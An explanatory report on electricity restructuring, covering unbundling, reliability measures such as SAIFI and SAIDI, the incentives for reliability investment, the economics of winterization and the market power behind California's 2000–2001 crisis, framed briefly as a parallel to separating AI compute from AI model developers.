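# Electricity restructuring, grid reliability and the case for separating AI compute from AI models

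## What was separated in electricity restructuring, and how is reliability measured?

Electricity restructuring is a group of reforms, most begun in the 1990s, that opened parts of electricity supply to competition. Before the reforms, one company in most places owned the power plants, the high-voltage lines and the local wires, and sold power to every household and business in its territory. Economists call this vertical integration. The reforms usually brought some degree of unbundling, which means separating those businesses from one another. This raised the question, still open, of whether a company that owns only one piece of the system has enough reason to spend money on keeping the whole system reliable and safe. Proposals to separate the companies that supply AI chips and data-center capacity from the companies that train AI models raise a similar question.

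### The stages of supply

Power reaches a customer in four stages: generation, transmission, distribution and retail. Generation turns fuel, falling water, wind or sunlight into electricity. Transmission carries it in bulk over long distances at high voltage. Raising the voltage lowers the current for the same power, and heat loss in the line rises with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the loss to a quarter. Distribution takes the power at lower voltage from a substation to homes and businesses. In retail, a company buys power wholesale, sets a tariff and bills customers. It need not own any equipment.

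A region's power plants and wires operate as a single system, whoever owns them. Storing electricity in large quantities is still expensive, so plants have to produce power at the moment customers use it. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), written by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale power sales and transmission, explains how operators keep that balance. The North American grid runs at a frequency of 60 cycles per second. Frequency rises when plants produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. A large deviation causes vibrations that can damage turbine blades.

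Several defenses act before any human operator can. The momentum of heavy spinning turbines slows the drop in frequency for an instant. Devices called governors then feed more steam to the turbines still running. If frequency keeps falling, relays cut off some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing, which is called load shedding. The sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can cause a dip in frequency from Miami to Toronto, and generators across the eastern half of the continent respond.

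Power also spreads over every available path, so operators cannot steer it down a chosen line as they would gas with a valve. A plant owner who neglects maintenance, or a line owner who lets trees grow too tall, can therefore cause problems for companies and customers hundreds of miles away.

### The integrated utility

According to the economist Paul Joskow's 2024 survey of US utility regulation, investor-owned utilities served about 75 percent of customers around 1985. Nearly all of these utilities combined generation, transmission, distribution and retail supply. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives served most of the rest. Most of these suppliers owned only local wires and bought their power from others.

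State commissions set the investor-owned utilities' prices through cost-of-service regulation. A commission approved the utility's expenses, added a return on the money it had invested, and set prices to bring in the total. For example, a utility with $600 million of approved yearly expenses and $5 billion of approved investment could collect $1 billion a year at an allowed return of 8 percent. Prices stayed in force until the next review, which could be several years away, so a utility that cut its costs in the meantime kept the savings. Joskow gives this delay, known as regulatory lag, as one reason real regulation never matched the textbook picture of automatic reimbursement.

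The commission also oversaw the utility's long-term planning. One company answered largely to one regulator for the plants, the lines and the wires.

### Degrees of unbundling

Governments have separated these businesses to very different depths.

| What is separate | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | One company keeps separate books for each stage | A utility that reports its network costs apart from its plant costs |
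| Management | One company runs each stage as its own division | An exception for small plant owners in Texas |
| Legal entity | Sister companies under one parent deal at arm's length | Texas utilities that kept their plants in an affiliate |
| System operation | An outside body runs the grid, while the utility keeps its plants and lines | Many utilities in the US Midwest |
| Ownership | Unrelated companies own the plants and the lines | England and Wales |

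The last four steps and their order come from *Vertical Integration and the Restructuring of the U.S. Electricity Industry* (Michaels, 2006), a Cato Institute paper that argues for integration. A government can combine these steps, so they are not a strict sequence. The outside body in the fourth row is an independent system operator (ISO), which runs the transmission grid and usually the wholesale market without owning plants or lines. A utility can hand control of its grid to an ISO and stay integrated in every other respect.

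Texas law allowed several degrees of separation. The Texas Legislature's *Utilities Code* required each utility to split by January 1, 2002 into a power generation company, a retail electric provider and a transmission and distribution utility. A utility could sell assets to a third party or create sister companies under a common parent. A later amendment let some utilities with no more than 400 megawatts of generating capacity keep generation as an internal division if they sold all the output to separate companies under long-term contracts. City-owned utilities and cooperatives were exempt from most of the chapter.

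"Divestiture" covers both a sale to an unrelated company and a transfer to an unregulated affiliate. Either way, the new owner is typically a merchant generator, which relies on market revenue and earns no regulated return on its costs. But a plant transferred to an affiliate may keep the same parent company, managers and staff, so its conduct may change less than that of a plant sold to an unrelated company.

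### Who separated what, and when

The US began opening electricity generation to independent companies before anyone broke up a utility. A 1978 federal law encouraged these companies to build certain small plants and plants that produce both heat and power, and a 1992 law widened the class of independent producers. Britain went further in 1990, when the government split the state-owned monopoly over generation and transmission in England and Wales into separate companies as part of privatization.

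In 1996 FERC ordered the utilities under its jurisdiction to open their transmission lines to all generators and wholesale customers, on published terms and at cost-based rates. Joskow explains that until then, an integrated utility had no general obligation to carry anyone else's power, and municipal utilities often brought antitrust complaints to get access. The 1996 orders governed conduct, so a utility could comply without selling any assets. FERC then strongly encouraged utilities to form ISOs.

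States went further, beginning with California in the late 1990s. Several separated ownership of generation from ownership of the wires, and most of those also let customers choose a retailer. Texas passed its law in 1999 and opened its retail market in January 2002. By then California's market had failed, and some states that had begun restructuring reversed course. Michigan later capped retail choice at 10 percent of its market.

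These reforms often came with temporary price freezes. Texas held base retail rates at their September 1999 level until the market opened. A company that cannot raise its prices has a strong reason to cut costs, including maintenance, whether or not it still owns power plants. A decline in reliability during those years could therefore come from the freeze rather than the separation.

Many states never separated their utilities. Giberson and Hartman (2023) sort the states into three groups in *Electric Paradigms*, a study for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors competition. In 18 states, regulated monopolies still generate, deliver and sell power, and don't belong to an ISO. In another 19, mostly monopoly utilities take part in ISO markets. The other 13 states and the District of Columbia have competing generators and retailers. Joskow counts about 12 states with full unbundling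 and retail competition. Yet ISOs cover regions with about two-thirds of US customers, which means many customers in ISO regions buy from an integrated utility.

Investment in that middle group looks much like it did under the old system. The group's utilities no longer run the grid, but R Street (2018) reports that they generally do not let market prices guide their behavior. State regulators still approve their investments, and captive customers still bear the costs.

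Even this sorting is rough, because Giberson and Hartman classify each state by what most of its customers face. They put California among the 19 states in the middle, although competitive generators hold a significant share of its market. Georgia and Oregon let some large customers shop for power but have no ISO. RESA, a trade group of retail sellers, argued in 2017 that only Texas had fully restructured, leaving its former utilities as wires companies.

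"Restructured" can therefore refer to the sale of power plants, retail choice, ISO membership, or some combination of these. A study of one of these changes is weak evidence about the others. A comparison that counts every ISO member as restructured will include many utilities whose ownership and regulation hardly changed.

### Four kinds of reliability

"Reliability" also has more than one meaning. Engineers use "adequacy" to mean having enough plants and lines to meet demand, with a margin for repairs and ordinary breakdowns. Adequacy depends on investment decisions made years ahead.

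Security is the ability to survive a sudden fault. The basic security rule, known as N-1, requires operators to run the grid so that losing the single most important plant or line will not overload the rest. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within normal limits and make it ready for another loss. A grid can have plenty of plants and still fail this test if operators load a few lines too heavily or do not notice that one has tripped.

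Resilience is a grid's ability to limit damage and restore service quickly after events beyond what planners designed for. After a complete blackout, operators need "black start" generators, which can restart with no outside power. Extreme weather can raise demand and disable power plants at the same time, according to NREL, a US government energy laboratory, so it strains both adequacy and resilience. If planners assume that plants break down independently when they calculate a reserve margin, that margin can prove too small when a cold spell stops many plants in the same night.

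Safety means protecting workers and the public from accidents such as electrocution, fires and releases of radiation. It can conflict with continuous service. Shutting down a reactor with a suspect valve, or switching off a line in a dry windstorm, protects people but reduces supply, so fewer outages don't prove that a company is safer.

In the United States, FERC has authority over the bulk power system, meaning generation and transmission, while state commissions regulate distribution and retail service. The federal standard for tree trimming generally applies to lines of 200 kilovolts and above, and state or local authorities deal with trees along lower-voltage lines.

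### Counting outages

Utilities measure the continuity of service with two averages. Eto, LaCommare and colleagues (2019), in *Distribution system versus bulk power system*, give the standard definitions, which come from the engineering association IEEE:

SAIFI = number of customer interruptions in a year ÷ number of customers served

SAIDI = total minutes of customer interruption in a year ÷ number of customers served

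Suppose a utility has 1,000 customers. In one year, 200 of them lose power for 90 minutes and 50 others lose it for 600 minutes. SAIFI is (200 + 50) ÷ 1,000, or 0.25 interruptions per customer. SAIDI is (200 × 90 + 50 × 600) ÷ 1,000, or 48 minutes per customer. The 50 customers with the long outage account for a fifth of SAIFI but more than three-fifths of SAIDI. A reader can't tell from either average that three-quarters of the customers had no outage.

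Under the IEEE standard, an interruption counts only if it lasts more than five minutes. Utilities report the figures with and without "major events", which are days when SAIDI passes a threshold calculated from the utility's previous five years. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes both versions. In EIA's *Reliability Metrics Using Any Method of U.S. Distribution System by State*, the average US customer in 2024 had 1.5 interruptions totaling 611 minutes. Without major events, the total was 126 minutes. EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) gives a slightly higher total of 11 hours and attributes 80 percent of it to major events.

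South Carolina, which Hurricane Helene struck in September 2024, is the extreme case. Its SAIDI jumped from 167 minutes in 2023 to 3,137 in 2024, while the figure without major events fell from 126 to 118. The second figure is usually better for judging whether a utility trims its trees and replaces old equipment, because a hurricane would outweigh everything else in the first. But it also excludes the days when years of neglect are most likely to show, so it is a poor guide to how a system copes with extremes.

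Restructuring is also hard to study because EIA began collecting these data only in 2013, more than a decade after most of the state reforms.

Most interruptions begin on local distribution wires. Eto and colleagues analyzed records volunteered by 90 utilities that together served 45 percent of US customers. Distribution accounted for at least 94 percent of SAIDI and 92 percent of SAIFI, and these shares were stable from 2008 to 2014. The exact percentages are uncertain because utilities use different voltages to separate local wires from the bulk system, but the imbalance is too large to be explained by those differences. Giberson and Hartman put the bulk system's share of customer interruptions at well under 1 percent. Eto's figures allow for up to 8 percent and are safer to use because they are based on the source each utility recorded for its own interruptions.

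Giberson and Hartman infer that restructuring should make no notable difference to most outages, since local wires remain a regulated monopoly in every state. That is a reasonable starting point, but it needs testing, because the company holding the monopoly often ended up with a different parent company, a smaller business and a period of frozen prices.

The famous blackouts began in generation or transmission. The blackout of August 2003 started on the high-voltage system in Ohio and spread through eastern Canada into New York and New England. In February 2021 the Texas grid operator ordered load shedding after many power plants failed in the cold. Annual averages are a poor measure of such rare events. A blackout that cut off every customer for two days once in twenty years would add an average of 144 minutes a year to SAIDI, more than all the ordinary interruptions of 2024, but only 0.05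 a year to SAIFI. Ten years of data would have an even chance of not including it.

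## Why could separation weaken or strengthen investment in reliability?

The owner of a power plant or power line weighs the cost of making it more reliable against their own gain, but much of the benefit goes to others. Separation changes how much of that benefit the owner receives, and economic theory gives reasons to expect both better and worse results.

### How separation could weaken investment

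An integrated utility that lets a plant fail has to find replacement power, deal with angry customers and answer to its regulator. After separation, these burdens fall on different companies. The merchant generator loses sales, but the retailer may have to buy replacement power at very high prices, and customers may lose power. Unless a contract or rule makes the generator pay for those losses, it has no financial reason to consider them.

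Plants and lines also depend on each other as investments. Michaels notes that a new line can substitute for a new local plant by bringing in power from far away, yet every plant needs a line to reach customers. A company that owns both can compare the options, while separate owners have to bargain, and whoever builds first takes a risk. Once a plant is built, the line owner could refuse to pay more than the plant's running cost, because the plant can't move. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and an investor who expects it will build less or insist on a long contract.

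The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, worried about lost coordination between plant developers and grid planners. It warned that developers were choosing sites near fuel, cooling water and an existing transmission line, and that planners could design new lines only after a developer announced a plant. Emergency measures to relieve overloaded lines rose by several hundred percent between 1998 and 2004, but low investment in lines and growing trade in power could explain much of that rise. NERC did not name any outage that separation had caused, and in 2006 Michaels knew of no public study that estimated separation's effect on reliability.

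Limited liability adds to the problem because shareholders can't lose more than they put in. The owner of a separated plant may be a small company with a large debt and few other assets. According to Michaels, independent generators borrowed most of the money for their building boom around 2000, and by 2004 lenders had taken back 90 gigawatts of plants. A heavily indebted owner gains from skimping on maintenance in every good year, while lenders and customers bear most of the loss in a bad one.

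### Reliability as a shared good

Joskow and Tirole (2007), in *Reliability and competitive electricity markets*, work out mathematically when competing generators and retailers would build the right amount of capacity. Their basic result favors markets, but only under five conditions:

- The wholesale price equals the full cost to society of supplying power at that moment.
- When power is short, the operator cuts customers off in an orderly way that uses every available plant.
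- Retailers pay the real-time price for whatever their customers use.
- Customers who respond to real-time prices never lose power, and retailers can choose when to cut off the rest.
- Customers differ in how much power they use, but not in when they use it.

Under these conditions, the price during a shortage rises to the value of lost load, which is what another unit of power would be worth to customers who have lost power. A price that high can pay for plants that run only a few hours a year.

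Joskow and Tirole call these assumptions very strong, and several don't hold on real grids. An operator usually can't disconnect one household at a time, so in a shortage it disconnects everyone on a local line. A retailer that paid for extra plants would protect its rivals' customers as well as its own, so each retailer has a reason to let the others pay.

A collapse of the whole network is a more serious problem than an orderly shortage. Generators have devices that disconnect them when voltage or frequency strays too far from normal, and *The economics of electricity reliability* explains that each disconnection pushes the grid further out of balance. Joskow and Tirole contrast a mattress maker, whose failure may help its competitors, with a farmer whose cows have mad cow disease, which can ruin the market for everyone's beef. Similarly, a working plant is worth the full value of lost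 load in an orderly shortage but almost nothing in a collapse, because it can't deliver its power. Most of New York's plants shut down in the August 2003 blackout, although the state had more capacity than it needed.

Standby capacity that prevents a collapse protects every company on the grid, including those that paid nothing for it. Joskow and Tirole conclude that companies left to themselves would provide too little of it. The system operator has to buy this capacity or make retailers buy it. Standby capacity and related services together require extra capacity of roughly 10 to 12 percent of demand.

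Integrated utilities had this problem before separation, since they also shared a grid with their neighbors. But a large utility suffered more of the damage from its own failures than the owner of a single plant does.

Even with reserve requirements, the incentive to invest can be fragile. When capacity is slightly tight, a small change in the reserves the operator requires can move the price from near running cost to near the value of lost load, so an investor's return depends on the operator's judgment.

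### Capped prices

Regulators usually cap wholesale prices because a generator with few rivals could charge almost anything in a shortage, but the cap can also discourage investment. A plant that costs $60,000 per megawatt a year to own and runs only 20 hours a year needs to earn $3,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) above its running cost. US caps were $1,000 per MWh or lower when Joskow and Tirole wrote, so such a plant would never recover its costs and nobody would build it. Joskow (2007), in *Capacity Payments in Imperfect Electricity Markets*, calls this shortfall "missing money" and traces it to various market imperfections.

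A high price cap may not reassure investors either, because a regulator can lower it after they have built their plants. One remedy is a capacity market, which pays plants for being available in a future period, separately from the energy they produce.

### How separation could strengthen investment

A merchant plant earns money from energy only when it runs. At $40 per MWh, a 1,000-megawatt plant that is down for a day loses $960,000 in sales, and it can lose many times more during a shortage. The owner of a regulated plant keeps collecting approved costs during a breakdown, at least until the next review. The merchant owner therefore has a stronger reason to prevent unplanned failures, called forced outages, and to schedule repairs for months when power is cheap. The effect on safety is less certain because the incentive rewards output. Maintenance at a nuclear reactor can prevent a breakdown,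 but it may also require a shutdown.

Specialists may also manage better. Pollitt, Sadeghi and Triebs (2024), in *The Effects of Vertical Separation and Competition*, suggest that improved management focus may be one source of savings after a sale. They also quote a utility manager who said that separation exposes the true costs of operation. In an integrated company, the cost of an unreliable plant can be hidden in the average price that all customers pay. A separate plant has its own accounts and contracts, so poor performance is easier to notice. Faults at the boundary between companies are an exception, because each company can blame the other.

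Separation can also remove a conflict of interest. An integrated utility might declare a line overloaded and cut its competitors' deliveries while its own plants keep running, but an operator that owns no plants has no motive to do this. Michaels cites the attorney Diana Moss, who concluded that more research was needed to tell how much of the rise in emergency measures was due to utilities favoring their own plants rather than to real emergencies.

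### The regulated utility's own distortions

Integrated utilities also had reasons to neglect reliability. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* (2024), a newsletter article, points out that a utility earns its regulated return only on capital, not on operating expenses such as tree trimming. At an allowed return of 8 percent, a utility that spends $10 million replacing wooden poles with metal ones earns $800,000 in the first year. If it spends the same money on trimming trees, it earns no profit, even if trimming would prevent more outages. Penalties for outages are weak, and regulators who want to keep rates low may allow less investment.

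The same bias can help reliability when reliability comes from equipment. A utility that profits from building will tend to have plenty of plants, and its customers pay for the surplus.

Separation doesn't remove this distortion. The article's main example is CenterPoint Energy, the Houston region's wires company, which stayed under cost-of-service regulation after the Texas split. Over a million customers there still had no power four days after Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024. Knowledge Problem favors price caps combined with penalties for outages, so that cheap preventive work becomes profitable.

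### A worked example

A hypothetical 500-megawatt plant would lose 50 hours of production, or 25,000 MWh, in a severe freeze. If such a freeze comes once in ten years on average, the expected loss is 2,500 MWh a year. The owner can prevent this loss by spending $4 million a year on winterization, which means protecting the plant and its fuel supply against cold. This example ignores the cost of fuel.

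| Freeze frequency | Value per MWh | Expected yearly gain | Gain minus $4 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | $1,000 (low price cap) | $2.5 million | –$1.5 million |
| Once in 10 years | $9,000 (high price cap) | $22.5 million | $18.5 million |
| Once in 10 years | $20,000 (value to customers) | $50 million | $46 million |
| Once in 50 years | $9,000 (high price cap) | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
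| Once in 50 years | $20,000 (value to customers) | $10 million | $6 million |

Winterization is worth its cost to customers at either frequency. With a freeze every ten years, it is also profitable for the owner if the price during the freeze exceeds $1,600. The owner would therefore gain from winterizing at a price of $9,000 but lose money at $1,000.

A capacity payment could make up for the low cap. The plant would miss out on $8,000 per MWh for an expected five hours a year, or $40,000 per megawatt and $20 million in all. But if the owner receives the $20 million whether or not the plant runs in the freeze, winterization still brings in only $2.5 million and is not worth buying. Joskow and Tirole's answer is to penalize plants that fail to deliver, and to include the capacity payment, spread over the hours of shortage, in the penalty. Here the penalty adds $8,000 per MWh to the $1,000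 of lost sales, which restores the full $9,000 incentive.

If a freeze comes once every fifty years on average, the expected profit at $9,000 is small and the risk is large. The owner would spend $120 million over 30 years with a 55 percent chance of seeing no freeze in that time, so a cautious owner may decline to invest.

Gruber, Gauster and colleagues (2021), in *Profitability and investment risk of Texan power system winterization*, made a much more detailed calculation for Texas, where the price could reach $9,000. They ran 71 years of past weather through a model of the 2021 power system and found nine severe shortages, or about one every eight years. None occurred between 1989 and 2021, so an owner judging from recent experience could easily have thought they were rarer.

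Gruber and colleagues estimated that winterizing the first gigawatt of Texas gas plants, along with their fuel supply, would have cost about $450 million and earned an expected $1.06 billion over 30 years. Yet the owner would have lost money in 16 percent of the simulated cases. For the tenth gigawatt, this rose to 36 percent, because each winterized plant leaves less of the shortage for the next one to fill. When they raised the discount rate, the yearly return an investor requires, from 5 to 10 percent, the amount worth winterizing fell from 15 gigawatts to 7. Owners of large fleets gain less, since extra output can lower the price their other plants receive. Gruber and colleagues suggest the risk of losing money as one possible reason many Texas owners had not winterized. They estimate that the shortages cost society 10 to 100 times as much as winterization would have.

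Mays, Craig and colleagues, who also studied the Texas blackouts, argue more generally that markets that leave investment to separate companies prepare too little for rare events, because investors dislike risk and can't trade enough of it away. Integration can reduce this risk. A price spike benefits generators and hurts retailers, and Michaels notes that these effects cancel out inside one company. A long-term contract between separate companies can have much the same effect. Mays and colleagues suggest requiring retailers to sign contracts in advance, or compensating customers for power they don't receive.

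Unlike the merchant owner, a regulated utility can recover the $4 million from customers if its commission approves the cost, so its profit doesn't depend on when the next freeze comes. The commission only has to decide whether the protection is worth the price to customers. But a commission under pressure to hold down rates may refuse. During a price freeze, the utility would have to pay the $4 million itself, and may decline for the same reasons as the merchant owner.

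### What separation costs

Economists have tried to measure the savings that a breakup would lose. They usually fit an equation for total cost to data from many utilities, then compare the predicted cost of one company that generates and delivers power with the combined cost of two companies that each do one of these jobs.

Michaels reviewed 11 such studies from the United States and Japan. Kaserman and Mayo (1991) found that integration saved an average-sized US utility 12 percent. Hayashi and colleagues (1997) put the savings at 9.2 to 24.2 percent, and Lee (1995) estimated that different kinds of breakup would lose 4.1 to 18.6 percent. For Japanese utilities, Nemoto and Goto (2004) found savings of 4.5 to 13.9 percent. Eftekhari (1989) instead concluded that smaller and less integrated utilities would be more efficient, but Michaels considers that study the least reliable.

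Most of these studies suggest that integration saves money, but how much is uncertain. Most of the utilities studied were integrated, so the researchers had little direct evidence of what a specialist would spend. The US data also end in 1992, before competitive wholesale markets existed.

Pollitt and colleagues studied the restructuring using data on 138 US utilities from 1994 to 2006. Of these, 29 divested at least half of their generating plant by book value. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. It compared the 29 utilities with those in states that did not restructure to measure the combined effect of competition and divestiture. It then compared them with utilities in restructured states that had kept their plants to measure the effect of divestiture alone.

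The combined effect was a saving in all three of Pollitt and colleagues' cost models. The saving was at most about 8.5 percent of the divested utilities' costs and may have been less than a third of that. For divestiture alone, two models showed a saving by 2006 and one showed a loss. When they modeled each stage separately, distribution became less efficient while the cost of obtaining power improved greatly. Part of the decline in distribution may be an accounting effect, because several states let utilities move fixed costs from generation to the wires.

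The evidence that competition cut costs is therefore better than the evidence that separation did. Pollitt and colleagues did not test whether competition required separation. They had no cost data for plants after a sale, so they used the price the utility paid for power instead. Most importantly, their models include no measure of outages, so a utility that stopped trimming trees would look more efficient even if its outages increased.

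### Predictions to test

Each mechanism would produce a different pattern in the record. If the need to earn revenue dominates, plants should break down less often after a sale, especially when prices are high. If the risk of rare events matters more, merchant plants should do well in ordinary years but badly in extreme weather, and worse than regulated plants in the same weather. If capped prices are the main problem, shortages should depend on the cap and the payment rules, regardless of who owns the plants.

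Lost coordination should cause problems between companies, such as too few lines for new plants or operators who don't know what is happening on a neighboring system. These problems should be worse where different companies own the plants and the lines than where an integrated utility has only handed operation of its grid to an ISO. If cost-of-service regulation is the main cause of neglect, integrated utilities and wires companies should have similar outages on their local lines, and those outages should fall once regulators impose real penalties. A recovery in reliability when a price freeze ends would be evidence that the freeze, rather than the sale of plants, had hurt reliability.

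## Did separation cause the California electricity crisis of 2000–2001?

In summer 2000 California's wholesale electricity prices were four to five times as high as in the two previous summers. By the following spring one of the state's largest utilities was bankrupt and the grid operator had cut off customers on several days. California had separated most gas-fired plants from its utilities a year or two before the crisis. It had also changed how the utilities bought power and what they could charge for it, and those changes caused much of the crisis.

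### The design

California opened its new market in April 1998. Its three investor-owned utilities sold most of their roughly 18,000 megawatts (MW) of gas-fired plants, mainly to five companies: AES, Duke, Dynegy, Mirant and Reliant. They kept their nuclear and hydroelectric plants and some expensive older contracts, which together made up about half of their original capacity. According to Joskow and Kahn's *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), no new plants entered the market between these sales and the crisis.

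The utilities still served about 90 percent of retail demand, so they had to buy much of their power from the new owners. State rules required them to buy it in two short-term markets. The Power Exchange held a daily auction for each hour of the next day, and the ISO ran a market to correct imbalances at the last moment. The rules allowed almost no long-term contracts until the fall of 2000, when regulators permitted some.

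Regulators also froze retail prices for most customers, at a level that left about $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for the power itself. They chose that figure in 1996, expecting wholesale prices of about $30. The utilities were supposed to use the difference to pay off nuclear plants and contracts that had cost more than they would be worth in a competitive market. The plan made no provision for wholesale prices above $60, and customers on frozen rates had no reason to use less power when it was scarce.

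### From high prices to blackouts

For two years the plan worked, and wholesale prices averaged $30. Then drought reduced hydroelectric output in the Pacific Northwest, which normally sold power to California. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, found that total demand in late summer 2000 was only 6 percent higher than a year earlier. But average imports fell from 6,764 MW to 3,627 MW, and the average load on the state's own fossil-fuel plants, nearly all gas-fired, rose from 5,690 MW to 10,007 MW.

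Running those plants had also become much more expensive. Natural gas cost more than twice as much as in 1999. Plants around Los Angeles needed permits for their nitrogen oxide emissions, and the permit price rose from $1 or $2 a pound to about $35 by late August. At that price, a gas turbine that emitted 5 pounds per MWh needed $175 worth of permits for each MWh.

In December 2000 the Power Exchange price averaged $386 per MWh. A utility that bought at that price and sold at $60 lost $326 per MWh, and earnings from the plants it had kept covered only part of the loss. The Power Exchange closed in January 2001, and a state agency took over most of the buying. Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy on April 6, and Southern California Edison threatened to do the same.

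A local blackout hit the San Francisco Bay Area during a heat wave in June 2000. On January 17 and 18, 2001, the ISO ordered rolling blackouts, cutting off several hundred thousand customers in northern California, one group after another. Blackouts on March 19 and 20 reached about 1.5 million customers across the state, and smaller ones followed on May 7 and 8.

California's demand is highest in summer and lowest in spring and fall, so the grid needed far less power in March than the 43,000 MW it delivered at its 1999 peak. But many plants were out of service, some on the orders of environmental regulators, and imports from the Northwest had dried up. Joskow and Kahn add that sellers may have been reluctant to supply utilities that might not pay. The state was short of working plants whose owners were willing to run them, and the utilities' insolvency probably made this shortage worse.

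### How a company can gain by idling a plant

A company with several plants can sometimes earn more by producing less. Suppose it has three 500-MW plants that each cost $50 per MWh to run. If all three run, the market price is $60. If the company idles one, the ISO has to call on a more expensive plant elsewhere and the price rises to $90.

| Company's profit in one hour | All three plants run | One plant is idle |
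|---|---|---|
| It sells everything at the market price | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| It has already sold 1,350 MW at $60 | $15,000 | –$500 |

In the first row, the company gives up $10 per MWh on the idle plant but earns an extra $30 per MWh on the other two, and it needs no agreement with its rivals to do this. In the second row, it has promised 90 percent of its capacity in advance. With one plant idle it can produce only 1,000 MW, so it has to buy the missing 350 MW at $90 and sell it at $60, which leaves it with a loss instead of the large gain in the first row.

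Idling a plant is profitable only when supply is tight. Joskow and Kahn estimated that in June 2000, removing 1,500 MW would have raised the price by about $36 at times of high demand but only $3 at lower demand.

They also looked for signs that companies were doing this. In June 2000 they found 96 hours when the price was high enough for almost any plant to make money and no congestion kept southern power from moving north. The five companies' southern California plants could have produced 11,308 MW in those hours but produced 7,394 on average. The ISO was holding at most 1,326 MW of the difference in reserve. That left almost 2,600 MW unexplained, or nearly a quarter of capacity. Breakdowns at similar plants had historically idled about 7.5 percent.

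In California, most merchant owners apparently did not run their plants fully when prices were high, even though they are supposed to have the strongest reason to do so. The exception was Duke, which had sold about 90 percent of its potential output in advance and ran its plants across the state within 3 percent of full capacity.

Outsiders can't easily tell a broken plant from one its owner has chosen to idle. When Joskow and Kahn counted only units producing some power in a given hour, the unexplained gap shrank to about 440 MW in June and disappeared in August. But this test treats every fully idle unit as broken, so it would miss the simplest form of withholding. In northern California, reserves could account for the whole gap.

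### How much of the price rise was market power?

Market power is a seller's ability to raise the price above the competitive level. To measure it, Borenstein and colleagues calculated what electricity would have cost in each hour from June 1998 to October 2000 if no company had withheld output. They ranked the gas plants by running cost, including fuel and permits, and subtracted the output of nuclear, hydroelectric and other plants from demand. They also accounted for the fact that a lower price would have attracted fewer imports. Then they simulated random plant breakdowns 100 times for each hour. Their competitive price was the running cost of the most expensive plant needed, averaged over the 100 simulations.

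Joskow and Kahn made a similar calculation from public data. The ranges below show their results for permit prices from zero to $35 a pound.

| 2000 | Actual price per MWh | Competitive price, Borenstein and colleagues | Competitive price, Joskow and Kahn |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | $120 | $54 | $65–75 |
| July | $106 | $59 | $59–67 |
| August | $166 | $76 | $87–105 |
| September | $115 | $77 | $74–89 |

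In August and September, even the competitive price was above the $60 that utilities could charge. If sellers had had no market power, utilities would still have lost money on the power they bought, though much less.

Borenstein and colleagues found that wholesale spending for June through October rose from $2.04 billion in 1999 to $8.98 billion in 2000. They attributed 59 percent of the increase, about $4.1 billion, to market power and 21 percent to higher production costs. The other 20 percent was extra profit that owners of cheaper plants would have earned even in a competitive market, because the most expensive plant running sets the price for all of them.

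Their results also suggest that sellers' behavior had not changed much. At a given level of demand on the gas plants, the markup was about the same share of the price in all three summers. In 2000, demand on those plants was high for many more hours and costs were higher, so the same percentage markup was worth far more money. The same companies had owned most of these plants in 1999, when there was no crisis.

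Several critics think these studies blame sellers too much. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* argues that a price equal to running cost would never pay for building a plant, so a markup doesn't prove market power. The point is sound in general, but Borenstein and colleagues allowed for real shortages by setting the competitive price at the legal maximum whenever simulated demand exceeded supply. They also found almost no markup from December to April in either winter, so they probably didn't leave out a large everyday cost.

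The economists Scott Harvey and William Hogan challenged Joskow and Kahn's data and their treatment of breakdowns. In response, Joskow and Kahn changed some of their methods, still found a large gap, and complained that Harvey and Hogan had offered no estimate of their own. Southern California Edison, one of the buyers, commissioned Joskow and Kahn's research, but Borenstein and colleagues reached similar results with confidential ISO data.

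Buyers also had strategies. Knowledge Problem's *The Well-beaten Dead Horse in California* points out that utilities could understate their needs in the day-ahead auction to push its price down, then buy the rest at the last moment. This late buying left the ISO to find more power at short notice, when few plants could still respond. *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, by Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, also found that one buyer had tried to hold prices down.

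Market power very likely accounted for a large part of the price rise. The 59 percent figure is less certain, because the method counts any other inefficiency, including confusion among sellers, as market power.

### Enron and the federal investigation

The energy trader Enron made money from gaps in the market's rules. CorpWatch's *US: Internal Memos Connect Enron to California Energy Crisis* describes a scheme called Ricochet, in which Enron sold California power outside the state and then sold it back, because the price cap applied only to power from within the state. The cap was $250 from August 2000, but the ISO would pay more in an emergency. Joskow and Kahn think this probably caused more emergencies, since generators stopped offering power in advance and waited for a higher last-minute price.

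Enron also overstated its customers' demand to the ISO, then cut the figure at the last minute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Notes Spark a Renewed Call for Refunds*. The power it had scheduled for the extra demand became a surplus, and the ISO bought surpluses at the real-time price without charging a penalty. A trader could do either of these things without owning a power plant in California.

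After a year-long investigation, FERC's staff concluded in *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) that many of these schemes broke market rules, and that some sellers had raised prices by submitting inflated bids. The staff also found manipulation in the natural gas market. Reliant bought and sold gas in rapid bursts at a trading point on the California border, which raised the price there by about $8.54 per million British thermal units in December 2000. An older plant burns roughly 10 million British thermal units of gas to produce a MWh, so this alone could add about $85 to the cost of each MWh. Five large trading companies admitted that employees had given false prices to the trade publications whose figures the market relied on.

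Even so, FERC's staff concluded that the root causes were a supply shortage and a "fatally flawed market design", and that manipulation would have failed in a sound market. The staff's report did not examine whether companies had physically withheld power, which FERC was investigating separately.

### Ownership or commitment?

Separation gave the plants' owners a motive to raise prices. The utilities bought more power than they sold, so they had nothing to gain from a high price. The companies that bought their plants had no retail customers to supply and could keep the whole increase. Under cost-of-service regulation, customers would also have paid only the running cost for power from the utilities' own plants, whatever the market price, though they would still have paid more for fuel and imports.

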